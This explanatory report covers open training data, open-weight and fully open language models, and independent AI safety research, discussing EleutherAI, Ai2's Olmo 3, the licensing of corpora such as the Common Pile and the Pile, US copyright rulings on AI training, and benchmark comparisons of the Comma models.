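# Open training data, open-weight models and independent AI safety research

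## What "open" means for data and models, and who depends on it

Independent AI safety research is the study of AI systems' risks and behaviour by people the systems' developers do not control. Non-profit groups, universities and small institutes do much of this work. Few can afford to train a large language model, so they mostly study models and datasets that others have put online for anyone to download. Developers use "open" for releases ranging from a single file of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, to every document the model learned from. How much they release determines which questions outsiders can study. In 2026 the US and Chinese governments both considered new restrictions on open models, so these distinctions now matter outside the field too.

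### How a language model is made

A language model learns from a training corpus, a large collection of text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict each next token in the corpus. After every batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Fine-tuning changes how a finished model behaves by training it further on a smaller dataset.

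*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually complete account of how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, trained the model family of the same name. The team gathered a pool of about 9 trillion tokens from web pages, academic PDFs, GitHub code, maths sites and Wikipedia. They removed duplicates, sorted the web pages by topic and quality, threw out the worst and repeated the best up to seven times, which left about 6 trillion tokens for pretraining. Next came midtraining, a much shorter stage on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen maths, code and reasoning, and then a stage on long documents. In post-training, the team fine-tuned the model on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers, and then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem and a program checks the answer and rewards it if it is correct.

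For the version with 32 billion weights, all this took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. That figure covers only the final recipe, not the research behind it.

When training ends, a developer has the final weights, the checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), the training corpus, the code that filtered the corpus, the training code and the logs. It could publish any of these, but many developers publish only the final weights.

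### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A closed model's weights are kept private by its developer. Outsiders use the model through a service run by the developer or a partner, often through an API, which sends their inputs to the hosted model and returns its outputs. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are closed models.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer publishes the training data. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are the usual examples. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the paper on the previous Olmo generation, classes Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 as open-weight only. Developers may also withhold some of the weights. Alibaba did not release the base model of Qwen 3 32B, the version before post-training, so outsiders cannot compare it with the post-trained model.

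Even a very permissive licence on a model's weights does not give researchers any of its training text. The Chinese model GLM 5.2, for example, was released under the MIT License, which allows any commercial use without caps or registration, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. Llama's terms are stricter and also cover text that Llama generates. The Olmo 3 team wanted to use SwallowMath, a set of maths pages rewritten by Llama, but it carried those restrictions, so they redid the rewriting with Qwen3.

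A fully open model comes with its weights, training data and training code, and usually its intermediate checkpoints. The non-profit EleutherAI released an early example, the Pythia suite of models, in 2023. It published the checkpoints and the order of the training data, so researchers can work out which documents a model had been trained on by any given checkpoint. Ai2 went further with Olmo 3 and released the data for every training stage, including the larger pools it drew the training mixes from, plus a 150-billion-token sample for people with less computing power.

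The Open Source Initiative, the organisation that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, draws the line somewhere else. Its Open Source AI Definition 1.0 requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose without asking. To make those freedoms usable the developer must supply the complete code, the parameters (which include the weights), and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. This does not always mean the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data by what the law allows:

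| Kind of data | What the developer must do |
| --- | --- |
| Open: anyone may copy and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Say where to get it |
| Obtainable, perhaps for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable, such as patient records | Describe it in detail |

The Initiative doesn't require developers to release all their training data because laws often permit training on data but forbid redistributing it. If the definition required all the data, only models built entirely from open data would qualify as open-source AI, which would exclude most medical models. Critics still want the full data so that models can be reproduced. The Initiative answers that its software definition never required reproducible builds either, although it made them possible.

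Volunteers tested existing models against the definition. Pythia, Olmo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because they had missing components or incompatible terms. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. The Initiative does not treat these results as certifications. Others apply the definition more loosely. For example, slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) list BLOOM, StarCoder and Falcon among examples of open-source AI.

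"Fully open" is a more useful standard than the Initiative's test for someone studying how training shapes behaviour. A developer could meet the Initiative's test with a list of web addresses for much of the corpus, but web pages disappear, as the Initiative itself concedes. When they do, a researcher cannot check whether a particular passage was in the training data. The Initiative's definition also mentions intermediate checkpoints only as something a release might include. Neither standard settles whether the people who wrote the documents agreed to their use in training, which is the question of whether the corpus is openly licensed.

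### When a closed model writes part of an open corpus

In July 2026 the machine learning researcher Ben Recht called for American investment in models with open weights, open source and an "open corpus". His *Public Intelligence* (2026) treats the data as the hard part, because money and goodwill can supply people and computing power, but copyright hinders access to the text. Later that week, in *Open and Shut* (2026), he restated the goal as a model that any team could build from scratch, given the corpus, the software and the computers, and praised Olmo as an example. But he saw a difficulty in Olmo's reliance on other models. Llama had supplied the annotations behind one of its maths datasets, Qwen had written some of the later training data, and some of the reasoning examples came from GPT-4. Recht is willing to count the annotated maths pages as open, since anyone can download them,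 but leaves the rest undecided.

According to the Olmo 3 paper, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 edited an existing maths set, and Google's Gemini produced some further reasoning. In the paper's table, these sources add up to about 8 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens, and some older datasets in the mix may contain more. That is very little next to the trillions of pretraining tokens, but it comes near the end of training, when studies cited by Ettinger and colleagues found that models memorise most. In small trial runs, one set of reasoning examples from GPT-4.1 and o4-mini raised a maths score by about 14 points. The team also used Google's open-weight Gemma 3 to filter data, by screening the PDFs for personal information.

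The text that GPT-4.1 wrote is included in the download, so researchers can still search the full corpus or retrain the model with part of it removed. But if Olmo picked up a habit from those examples, researchers can find the examples but cannot find out what in OpenAI's training led GPT-4.1 to write them that way. They also cannot count on regenerating the dataset once OpenAI retires GPT-4.1. Olmo still meets the definition of a fully open model, which concerns what the developer releases and not who or what wrote it, so researchers cannot learn about these limits from the label alone.

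### What makes safety research independent

Research is independent to the extent that the model's developer cannot choose the topic, withdraw access to the model, or decide whether the results are published.

An employee of the developer usually fails on all three counts. A professor with an ordinary API account can pick her own topic and publish what she likes, but the company can close her account or retire the model halfway through the study, and its safeguards limit what she can ask. In July 2026, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, tried to use leading American models to analyse a break-in to its own systems. The models' safeguards blocked the work, Straight Arrow News reported, and the company turned to GLM 5.2. Hugging Face was responding to an incident, not doing research, but a study of attacks would face the same limits.

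Once a model's weights have been downloaded, nobody can withdraw access to them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the benefits of running a model on one's own machines, along with a version that never changes and no dependence on an outside party. It also calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B at reduced precision takes at least eight H100 chips, about $200,000 of hardware before servers, and that running it at the original precision takes about $300,000. A model that is free to download can therefore still be too expensive for a university group to run. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, offers safety researchers free use of its *Compute Cluster* of 80 Nvidia A100 chips because many people outside industry cannot pay to run large models.

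Under this definition, Ai2's own studies of Olmo are not independent research, because Ai2 developed the model. But outsiders can redo the work from the same data and checkpoints. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) lists groups at Northeastern, Johns Hopkins and the University of Texas at Austin, among others, that have run their own studies on Olmo.

The three questions also don't cover funding. Hugging Face and Stability AI have funded EleutherAI, and Nvidia pays for part of Ai2's computing. These companies have a commercial interest in open models, which is relevant when the groups they fund argue for openness. Still, funding researchers gives a company less control over them than being able to switch off a model they use.

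### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a server on the chat platform Discord, where Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao gathered people who wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open. OpenAI had described the model but had not released its weights. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025), Stella Biderman, now the group's executive director, said she did not want developers to "control who can do what studies".

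The volunteers released the Pile, a training corpus, at the end of 2020. They then released the models GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022, which was for a time the largest open-source language model in the world. They did this work in their spare time, and the group's leaders came to think that most people could not sustain cutting-edge research on top of a forty-hour week. In early 2023 the group incorporated as a non-profit institute, which The NonProfit Times reported would let more than 20 contributors work full time.

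EleutherAI also moved from supplying models to studying them, as other organisations were by then releasing large models. Pythia dates from that year. The institute now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. It builds open infrastructure, including the Common Pile, an openly licensed corpus, and widely used software for testing models. It also studies how models learn and works on safety, where it develops safeguards that survive fine-tuning of open-weight models and studies failures such as deception. EleutherAI and FAR.AI, another safety non-profit, run an accelerator programme for research on safer pretraining.

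EleutherAI's annual budget in early 2025 was under $3 million, funded by Open Philanthropy, the Omidyar Network and the two companies already named. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that staff who left for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google tripled or quadrupled their pay. Biderman had turned down a venture capitalist who offered to raise $100 million if EleutherAI gave up its charitable status. One training run on the scale of Olmo 3 would use nearly the whole year's budget. EleutherAI can build datasets and train modest models, but for work on large models it needs weights released by others.

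### The other groups

Most independent safety researchers release no large models of their own. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists a fairly representative group of them as authors, from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Mila in Montreal, the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the British government's AI Security Institute. Some of these organizations have much more money than EleutherAI. FAR.AI alone secured over $30 million in funding commitments in 2025 (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). But when their work needs a large model's weights or training data, they mainly use what others release.

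A few university laboratories also publish data on a small scale. *Safety Pretraining*, a project by Maini, Goyal and colleagues led from Carnegie Mellon, offers code, data and weights for a model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Very few groups release a corpus together with a large model. Besides their own institute, Ettinger and colleagues name three. Marin began at Stanford, and the non-profit Open Athena helps to build it. Apertus comes from a Swiss team of public universities and the national supercomputing centre. LLM360 made Amber and CrystalCoder and, more recently, K2-V2. Apertus and K2-V2 have 70 billion weights each, about twice as many as the largest Olmo 3.

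Ai2 is the best documented of these and shows how precarious the supply is. In March 2026 it had roughly 200 people, major funding from a philanthropic entity tied to the late Paul Allen's estate, and a five-year, $152 million project with the National Science Foundation and Nvidia to build open models for science. That month its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned to work on frontier-scale AI. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it is "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to ask whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money.

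Ai2 has kept releasing models and software, including Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7-billion-weight model, in March 2026 and new training software for larger models in October. It is less clear whether Ai2 is keeping up with other developers. In the team's own tests, the best 32-billion-weight Olmo beat Qwen 3 32B on a 2025 mathematics competition, 78.1 to 70.9, but lost to it on graduate-level science questions, 57.5 to 67.3. In *Farewell Ai2*, written when he left, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the Olmo models, called the work influential but "far from the frontier in performance", even among models of similar size.

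## When a training dataset is openly licensed

Anyone can download the corpus behind Olmo, but most of the people who wrote the text in it never gave Ai2 permission to share it. A corpus is openly licensed only if every document in it is in the public domain or has a licence from the rights holder that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. If the builders of a corpus had no right to publish some of the text, rights holders can force the corpus offline, and other groups then struggle to repeat the studies that used it.

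### The Open Definition

In June 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte corpus made only of public-domain and openly licensed text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) uses version 2.1 of the Open Definition, a standard published by the Open Knowledge Foundation, to decide which licenses count as open.

A licence counts as open only if it is free of charge and irrevocably lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the work for any purpose. It must also let people take out part of the work and combine it with other works, as the builders of a corpus do. The licence may still require users to credit the author, keep the copyright notice, label their changes, or pass the work on under the same terms (share-alike). The work must be available as a whole, in a form that a computer can process, for no more than a reasonable one-time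 copying cost.

Most of the open text on the web uses licences written by Creative Commons, a non-profit. CC BY requires credit, and CC BY-SA also requires adapted versions to be shared under the same or a compatible licence. Both meet the Open Definition, and Creative Commons (2013) announced the formal approval of version 4.0 of each. The MIT License, common for software, also meets it. Open Knowledge's *Non-Conformant Licenses* explains that Creative Commons' non-commercial (NC) and no-derivatives (ND) licences do not, because NC licences forbid commercial use and ND licences forbid sharing adapted versions.

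EleutherAI turns away text licensed only for non-commercial use, although as a non-profit it could probably honour that condition itself. If it included such text, it could not offer the corpus to everyone for any purpose, and companies that build on open datasets would have to sort through the corpus first.

An open licence also doesn't show that the author wanted a language model to learn from the work. Kandpal and colleagues concede this, though they point out that most open licences grant rights in all formats "now known or hereafter devised". Attribution is also a problem, because a corpus can list the author of each document, but nobody can yet reliably trace a model's answer back to the documents that influenced it. KL3M, another corpus built with copyright in mind, is stricter. It excludes CC BY-SA text such as Wikipedia because any contributor might sue over the share-alike terms,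 which leaves almost nothing but government documents.

### A licence on the collection does not cover the documents

A dataset is not necessarily openly licensed just because people can download it or its web page displays an open licence, though people often treat it as if it were. In June 2024 Mozilla and EleutherAI brought together 30 people who build or study open datasets. The resulting guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes three levels of openness.

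| What the builders provide | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Enough documentation to rebuild a similar dataset | mC4 |
| Documentation and a free download | The Pile, Dolma, FineWeb |
| Documentation, a free download and openly licensed contents | Common Pile, Common Corpus |

Dolma, the corpus Ai2 built for Olmo, and FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, both carry the Open Data Commons Attribution License, or ODC-By. The preamble of SPDX's *Open Data Commons Attribution License v1.0* limits the licence to "the rights over the Database, and not the contents". Such a licence is useful because collecting and arranging material creates separate rights in some places, such as the EU's database right. Ai2 can license its arrangement of Dolma, but not a blog post that belongs to somebody else. Baack and colleagues report that many people nonetheless believe Dolma is openly licensed.

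The same test gives less obvious results for individual documents:

| Document | Openly licensed? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A research paper under CC BY | Yes | The author allows any use with credit |
| A blog under CC BY-NC | No | The author forbids commercial use |
| A forum thread inside an ODC-By corpus | Depends on the forum | ODC-By does not reach the thread |
| A US government report that quotes a book in copyright | The report is, the quotation may not be | Federal employees' writing is in the public domain, but the book is not |
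| A video under CC BY, uploaded by someone who does not own it | No | The uploader had no rights to give |
| Text from a model trained on unlicensed text | Unsettled | Nobody has established who may license it |

A forum thread's licence depends on the site's terms. Stack Exchange publishes its users' questions and answers under CC BY-SA, so they are open in any corpus. Hacker News has no open licence, so its threads are not openly licensed, even though an earlier dataset, the Open License Corpus, included them. A paper's author chooses its licence. Only about 15% of the papers on the preprint server arXiv had a licence that EleutherAI could accept, but arXiv dedicates all abstracts to the public domain. The Common Pile therefore includes the abstract of every arXiv paper but the full text of relatively few.

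The Common Pile includes government documents with quotations that may not be openly licensed, and its paper discloses this. But the dataset excludes model-written text, so the reasoning examples that GPT-4.1 wrote for Olmo 3 would not qualify, whatever licence Ai2 attached to them.

### Licence laundering

Licence laundering happens when someone reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to grant. The false licence looks just like a real one, and it spreads as others copy the work with it. To avoid this, Kandpal and colleagues accepted only sources where they were confident that the rights holder had supplied the licence. They rejected OpenAlex, a research paper catalogue with unreliable licence data, and YouTube Commons, a ready-made set of transcripts. Instead of using YouTube Commons, they hand-picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels that publish their own original material.

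Even an accurate licence label can cause errors if it covers only part of a page. A program that searches web pages for Creative Commons markers will also pick up a fully copyrighted article illustrated with one CC BY photograph. To catch such errors, the team checked the 1,000 largest websites in its results by hand and kept only those whose entire content was under an open licence.

They don't claim to have caught everything, and other corpora are harder to check. The Mozilla and EleutherAI guidance puts Common Corpus at its highest level of openness, but Common Corpus uses OpenAlex and does not keep licence information for every document, so outsiders can't fully verify its openness.

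### What happened to the Pile

EleutherAI had learned about these risks from its first corpus, the Pile, which it released on 31 December 2020. The Pile contained 886 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. About an eighth of that was Books3, a set of books copied from a piracy site called Bibliotik. The Pile also included subtitles scraped from YouTube, which YouTube considers a breach of its terms. EleutherAI disclosed all this and stated that the Pile included unlicensed data that was already in wide use.

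In July 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got Books3 taken offline with notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, the US law that rights holders use to demand removal of infringing copies. By 2024 the Pile itself was no longer on its original site, though people still shared copies elsewhere. According to Fox Rothschild's *All Shook Up* (2026), the owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley sued Anthropic in October 2026, alleging that it took their lyrics from sources including the Pile and Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web.

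EleutherAI trained its Pythia models on the Pile. The models' weights and checkpoints are still available, but researchers who want to know whether Pythia saw a certain passage now need an old copy of the corpus, which may contain pirated books. Several organisations told EleutherAI that they wanted to use the Pile but could not, for legal or ethical reasons. This defeated much of the Pile's purpose, because EleutherAI wants many groups to reuse one default corpus for years, so that differences between their models don't come from the data. EleutherAI concluded that only openly licensed text would be adopted widely enough.

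Removing text from a published dataset leaves old copies in circulation, so researchers end up with different versions. Baack and colleagues recommend that dataset builders give people a way to request removal and ask users to switch to the updated version. They also admit that continuous removals conflict with keeping a dataset verifiably identical over time, which researchers need to repeat an experiment.

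### What US courts have decided

US courts have not settled whether companies may train on copyrighted text without permission. The answer depends on fair use, a defence that excuses some unauthorised copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market. A use that does something new with the work, which judges call transformative, is more likely to qualify.

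In June 2025 two federal judges in California sided with AI developers on training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on lawfully acquired books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 and that it covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before fees. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also found fair use, but only on the evidence before him. He warned that a better-prepared plaintiff might win by showing that a model's output floods the market for human work, according to Legal 500's *AI Training And Fair Use After The First Appellate Ruling* (2026).

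On 29 September 2026, however, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, and it held that ROSS Intelligence, a legal research company, had infringed the copyright in Thomson Reuters' summaries of court opinions by training a search tool on them. ROSS meant to compete with Thomson Reuters, and it could have trained on the opinions themselves, which are free. "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying," the court wrote. The judges distinguished ROSS's tool, which could only find existing passages, from models that generate text, so the ruling does not settle the chatbot cases.

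The Third Circuit counted harm to a developing market for licensing text as training data, but both California judges had refused to count lost licensing fees. Judge Chhabria refused because he found the argument circular, since a developer owes a fee only if the use needs permission. Baker Botts' *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) suggests that the two approaches may be compatible if lost fees matter only when the training isn't transformative.

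The largest pending case combines 12 lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft in New York, including one from The New York Times. The US government has backed the companies' position on training, Law360 reported in *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. The news publishers, who assert rights in 10.8 million works, were still waiting for a ruling at the start of November 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

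### Training on a corpus and publishing it

Even a complete victory for OpenAI would leave open research groups with much of the problem. Copyright gives owners separate control over copying a work and distributing it. Judge Alsup found training transformative because the developer uses books to make something very different from a book. A group that publishes a corpus can't simply rely on that argument, because anyone who downloads the corpus gets the original text.

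Courts in the California cases have already treated these acts separately. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) stresses that Anthropic won on training but still faced liability for copying and keeping pirated books. Meta also won on training, but the authors are still pursuing a claim that it uploaded copyrighted books to others through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system. The *Bartz* ruling allows a company to buy a printed book, scan it and train on the scan, but it doesn't give anyone permission to post the scan online for other researchers.

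None of these decisions concerned a non-profit group that publishes a corpus for research, and a judge might treat such a group more favourably. The US Copyright Office said in May 2025 that non-commercial research is likely to be fair use if the outputs do not reproduce the works, according to The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). That view helps a university that trains a model for study more than it helps a group that offers the full works for download. An open licence avoids this uncertainty because it permits both training and sharing.

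### Websites that refuse crawlers

The supply of web text is also shrinking. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. Crawlers can ignore the request, but owners can also block them outright, for example with a one-click setting from the network company Cloudflare. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group that audits AI training data, described the trend in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). Kandpal and colleagues take the sharp rise in blocking from mid-2023 as evidence that many owners do not want their work used for training.

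These tools let owners specify who may copy a page but not how the copy may be used. An owner who objects only to commercial chatbots may therefore shut out Common Crawl, which researchers and non-profits depend on. Large companies can pay for access, and some have signed exclusive licensing deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Baack and colleagues want signals that would let owners allow some uses and refuse others.

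Permission to crawl a page is also separate from its licence. A page that allows crawling may still be fully copyrighted, and a CC BY page remains openly licensed even if its owner blocks every crawler. Rights and access also differ for old books. Google has scanned a large share of the world's digitised books, but researchers cannot bulk-download even those that Google considers public domain.

### The EU's training-data summary

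The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, using a template from the European Commission. This requirement took effect in August 2025.

In *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) graded five published summaries of training data. Four passed, including those for Hugging Face's SmolLM and the Swiss model Apertus, which got top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed. As of 4 March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary, although some companies had included a paragraph or two about data in other documents.

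The five summaries show that a small team can manage the task, so a rich company can't easily argue that it is too burdensome. But there are only five, all from developers who chose to publish, so they can't show how well small developers comply in general. The Commission could not enforce the duty in March and was due to gain that power later in 2026, so the finding describes what companies did while they faced no penalty from the Commission.

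A researcher can use a summary to learn roughly where a model's training text came from, but needs the corpus itself to see which documents the model learned from.

### Whether liability punishes disclosure

Google described the data behind T5, and Meta did the same for its first Llama model, but both now disclose much less. Baack and colleagues report that developers commonly blame the threat of lawsuits. A rights holder needs evidence of copying, and a developer who publishes a corpus provides it. The law may therefore put the most pressure on developers whose data outsiders can inspect, and they are often the least able to pay. Anthropic's settlement was $1.5 billion, while EleutherAI's annual budget in early 2025 was less than $3 million. Recht complains more bluntly in *Open and Shut* that the authorities hunt the people who run free online libraries, while AI entrepreneurs can afford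 billion-dollar settlements.

The record supports this only in part. When three authors sued Anthropic in 2024, they could point to Books3 because the contents of the Pile were public. But the settlement paid for books that Anthropic had downloaded from two other pirate libraries, and Anthropic had not published a list of those books. Secrecy made the copying harder to find, but Anthropic still paid. Developers also have commercial reasons to hide their data, as Blankvoort and colleagues point out, and these would remain if the lawsuits stopped.

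Rights holders reply that the wrong lies in the copying. In a brief filed on 23 October 2026, the news publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft argued that training on their articles is not fair use and that they never gave an implied licence, according to *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) from PayAuthors, a site that serves authors. On this view, a developer who admits to unlicensed copying still owes the owner. EleutherAI presents the Common Pile as evidence that developers can train a capable model without copyrighted text, and rights holders could use the same evidence to argue that the copying was never necessary.

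A ruling that training is not fair use might hurt open developers most. In *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026), the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, warns that only the largest companies would then be able to pay for text. It also fears the opposite ruling, because a blanket right to copy would push publishers to restrict access to the sources that Wikipedia's volunteers rely on.

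Baack and colleagues propose a narrower remedy, a "safe harbor" that would give dataset builders time to correct licensing errors before they face legal consequences. This would help a group like EleutherAI if a document wrongly labelled as openly licensed slipped into the Common Pile, but it would do little for a corpus like the Pile, whose builders knew they had no licence for much of the text.

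## Whether openly licensed text is enough to train a useful model

EleutherAI and its partners built the Common Pile to find out how good a model can be if it learns only from text that anyone may share. Kandpal and colleagues knew of no earlier model with 7 billion parameters (weights) that had been trained on a trillion tokens of such text alone, so they trained two. These models roughly match the Llama models Meta released in 2023 but are well behind those developers were releasing by 2025. Groups that later built larger open corpora mostly dropped the strict licence requirement.

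### From 30 sources to a training mixture

The team collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources. Almost two thirds of it is computer code, and US patents make up about a terabyte. The rest includes research papers, court decisions, parliamentary debates, books published before 1929, wikis, question-and-answer sites and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos. Ordinary web pages, the main source of text in most corpora, make up only 260 gigabytes because few of them have an open licence.

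The team then cleaned the text, choosing filters to suit each source:

- A language classifier removed documents that were not in English.
- A quality classifier, set to a very low threshold, removed the noisiest web pages.
- A word-frequency test removed badly scanned documents, since garbled words are improbable in normal English.
- Two classifiers removed toxic text, and simple pattern-matching replaced email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders.
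- Further patterns stripped out page numbers, licence notices and other boilerplate.
- A search across all sources removed near-duplicates, meaning documents that shared more than 90% of their 20-word sequences.

Code went through its own filters, which kept 15 languages and favoured well-documented, educational files. About 5% of the code passed. In total, 1,838 gigabytes remained, or about 460 billion tokens at the team's ratio of four bytes per token.

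Next, the team decided how much of the training data should come from each source. They trained a separate model with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each source that was large enough, then tested it. They set the proportions by hand, repeating the sources that produced good models and cutting back the others. They assumed that the sources too small to test were good and repeated those too, up to six times in a run of one trillion tokens. An automatic method for choosing the proportions did no better.

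| Source | Collected (GB) | After filtering (GB) | Times repeated | Share of training tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research papers (peS2o) | 188 | 183 | 6 | 27.4% |
| Stack Exchange | 104 | 90 | 6 | 13.5% |
| Code (Stack v2) | 4,775 | 260 | 2 | 13.0% |
| Openly licensed web pages | 260 | 58 | 6 | 8.7% |
| Wikipedia and its sister sites | 91 | 57 | 6 | 8.6% |
| US patents | 1,003 | 661 | 0.25 | 4.1% |
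| The other 24 sources | 1,137 | 529 | 0.25 to 6 | 24.7% |

The team could tell little about a source's quality from its size. Patents are the largest source after filtering, but the model is trained on only a quarter of them.

### Comparing corpora with small models

To compare this mixture with six other corpora, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each. KL3M, the Open License Corpus and Common Corpus were also intended to be openly licensed, while the Pile, OSCAR and FineWeb contain unlicensed text. The team tested each model on seven multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC (school science), MMLU (exam questions from many subjects), HellaSwag (predicting how an everyday scene continues) and PIQA (practical physical tasks).

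| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | Average of all seven |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 36.2 |
| Open License Corpus | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 37.6 |
| Common Pile mixture | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 40.9 |
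| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 43.7 |

The Common Pile mixture beat the three other openly licensed corpora on every test. It also beat the Pile on all but two, PIQA and CommonsenseQA. The paper's text lists HellaSwag as another loss to the Pile, but the Common Pile's score is higher. Against FineWeb, the best of the web corpora, it scored about as well on science and exam questions but clearly lower on everyday knowledge. HellaSwag scores depend heavily on training text such as personal blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sports, and the Common Pile has little of any of these.

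KL3M came last although it is more than three times the size of the Open License Corpus (3 terabytes versus 0.85). It consists almost entirely of government documents, so variety probably mattered more than size. Size could hardly have mattered much, since 28 billion tokens is a small fraction of any of these corpora. The experiment therefore provides a lot of evidence about the quality of openly licensed text but almost none about whether there is enough of it.

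The comparison with Common Corpus is also a little unfair, because that corpus covers many languages and the tests are in English. The MMLU scores are all close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so a gap of a point or two there means little. The Common Pile includes some question-and-answer datasets that resemble the tests, which could have raised its scores, but the average only fell from 40.8 to 40.0 when the team left them out.

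### The Comma models

In the larger experiment, the team trained two models with 7 billion parameters each, Comma v0.1-1T on one trillion tokens and Comma v0.1-2T on two trillion. They also built a new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, from openly licensed text. Near the end of each run, they switched to a smaller set of high-quality sources, then averaged ten checkpoints from that last stage to get the final model.

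"The Common Pile v0.1" compares each Comma model with models of about the same size trained on the same number of tokens. Two of its 11 tests, HumanEval and MBPP, cover programming, and a problem in them counts as solved if any of ten attempts works.

| Test | Llama 1 7B | Comma 1T | Llama 2 7B | Comma 2T | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training tokens (trillions) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
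| ARC, harder questions | 44.5 | 52.8 | 48.5 | 45.8 | 57.2 |
| MMLU | 34.8 | 42.4 | 45.8 | 49.8 | 77.0 |
| HellaSwag | 76.2 | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 77.0 |
| PIQA | 77.2 | 70.8 | 76.7 | 72.5 | 78.2 |
| HumanEval | 19.9 | 36.5 | 26.1 | 44.2 | 94.5 |
| MBPP | 27.9 | 35.5 | 28.5 | 41.5 | 67.5 |
| Average of all 11 | 53.4 | 54.7 | 55.8 | 57.4 | 71.3 |

Each Comma model has a higher average score than the Llama model it was compared with, but only because of the two programming tests. Without them, Llama 1 leads by 59.9 to 58.9 and Llama 2 by 62.1 to 60.6. Kandpal and colleagues report that Comma 1T won more than half of the tests, which is true against the three models in their main chart, but it leads on only five of the 11 when the two other models in their appendix are included. Among models trained on two trillion tokens, DeepSeek's early 7-billion-parameter model had a higher average than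 Comma, 58.8 to 57.4.

"Comparable to Llama" is still a fair description. The result also doesn't seem to depend on a lucky choice of settings. Two further runs with a larger batch size gave almost the same average, even though one of them also changed the order of the data.

Qwen3 8B is far ahead on most tests, but not on HellaSwag, where it scored 77.0 after 36 trillion training tokens and Llama 1 scored 76.2 after one trillion. Comma's low HellaSwag score therefore seems to come from kinds of text missing from its training data, which more training on the same corpus would not fix. Comma matches or beats Llama on MMLU and programming, and Qwen3's lead there probably comes from much more training and newer methods.

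### How far the text stretches

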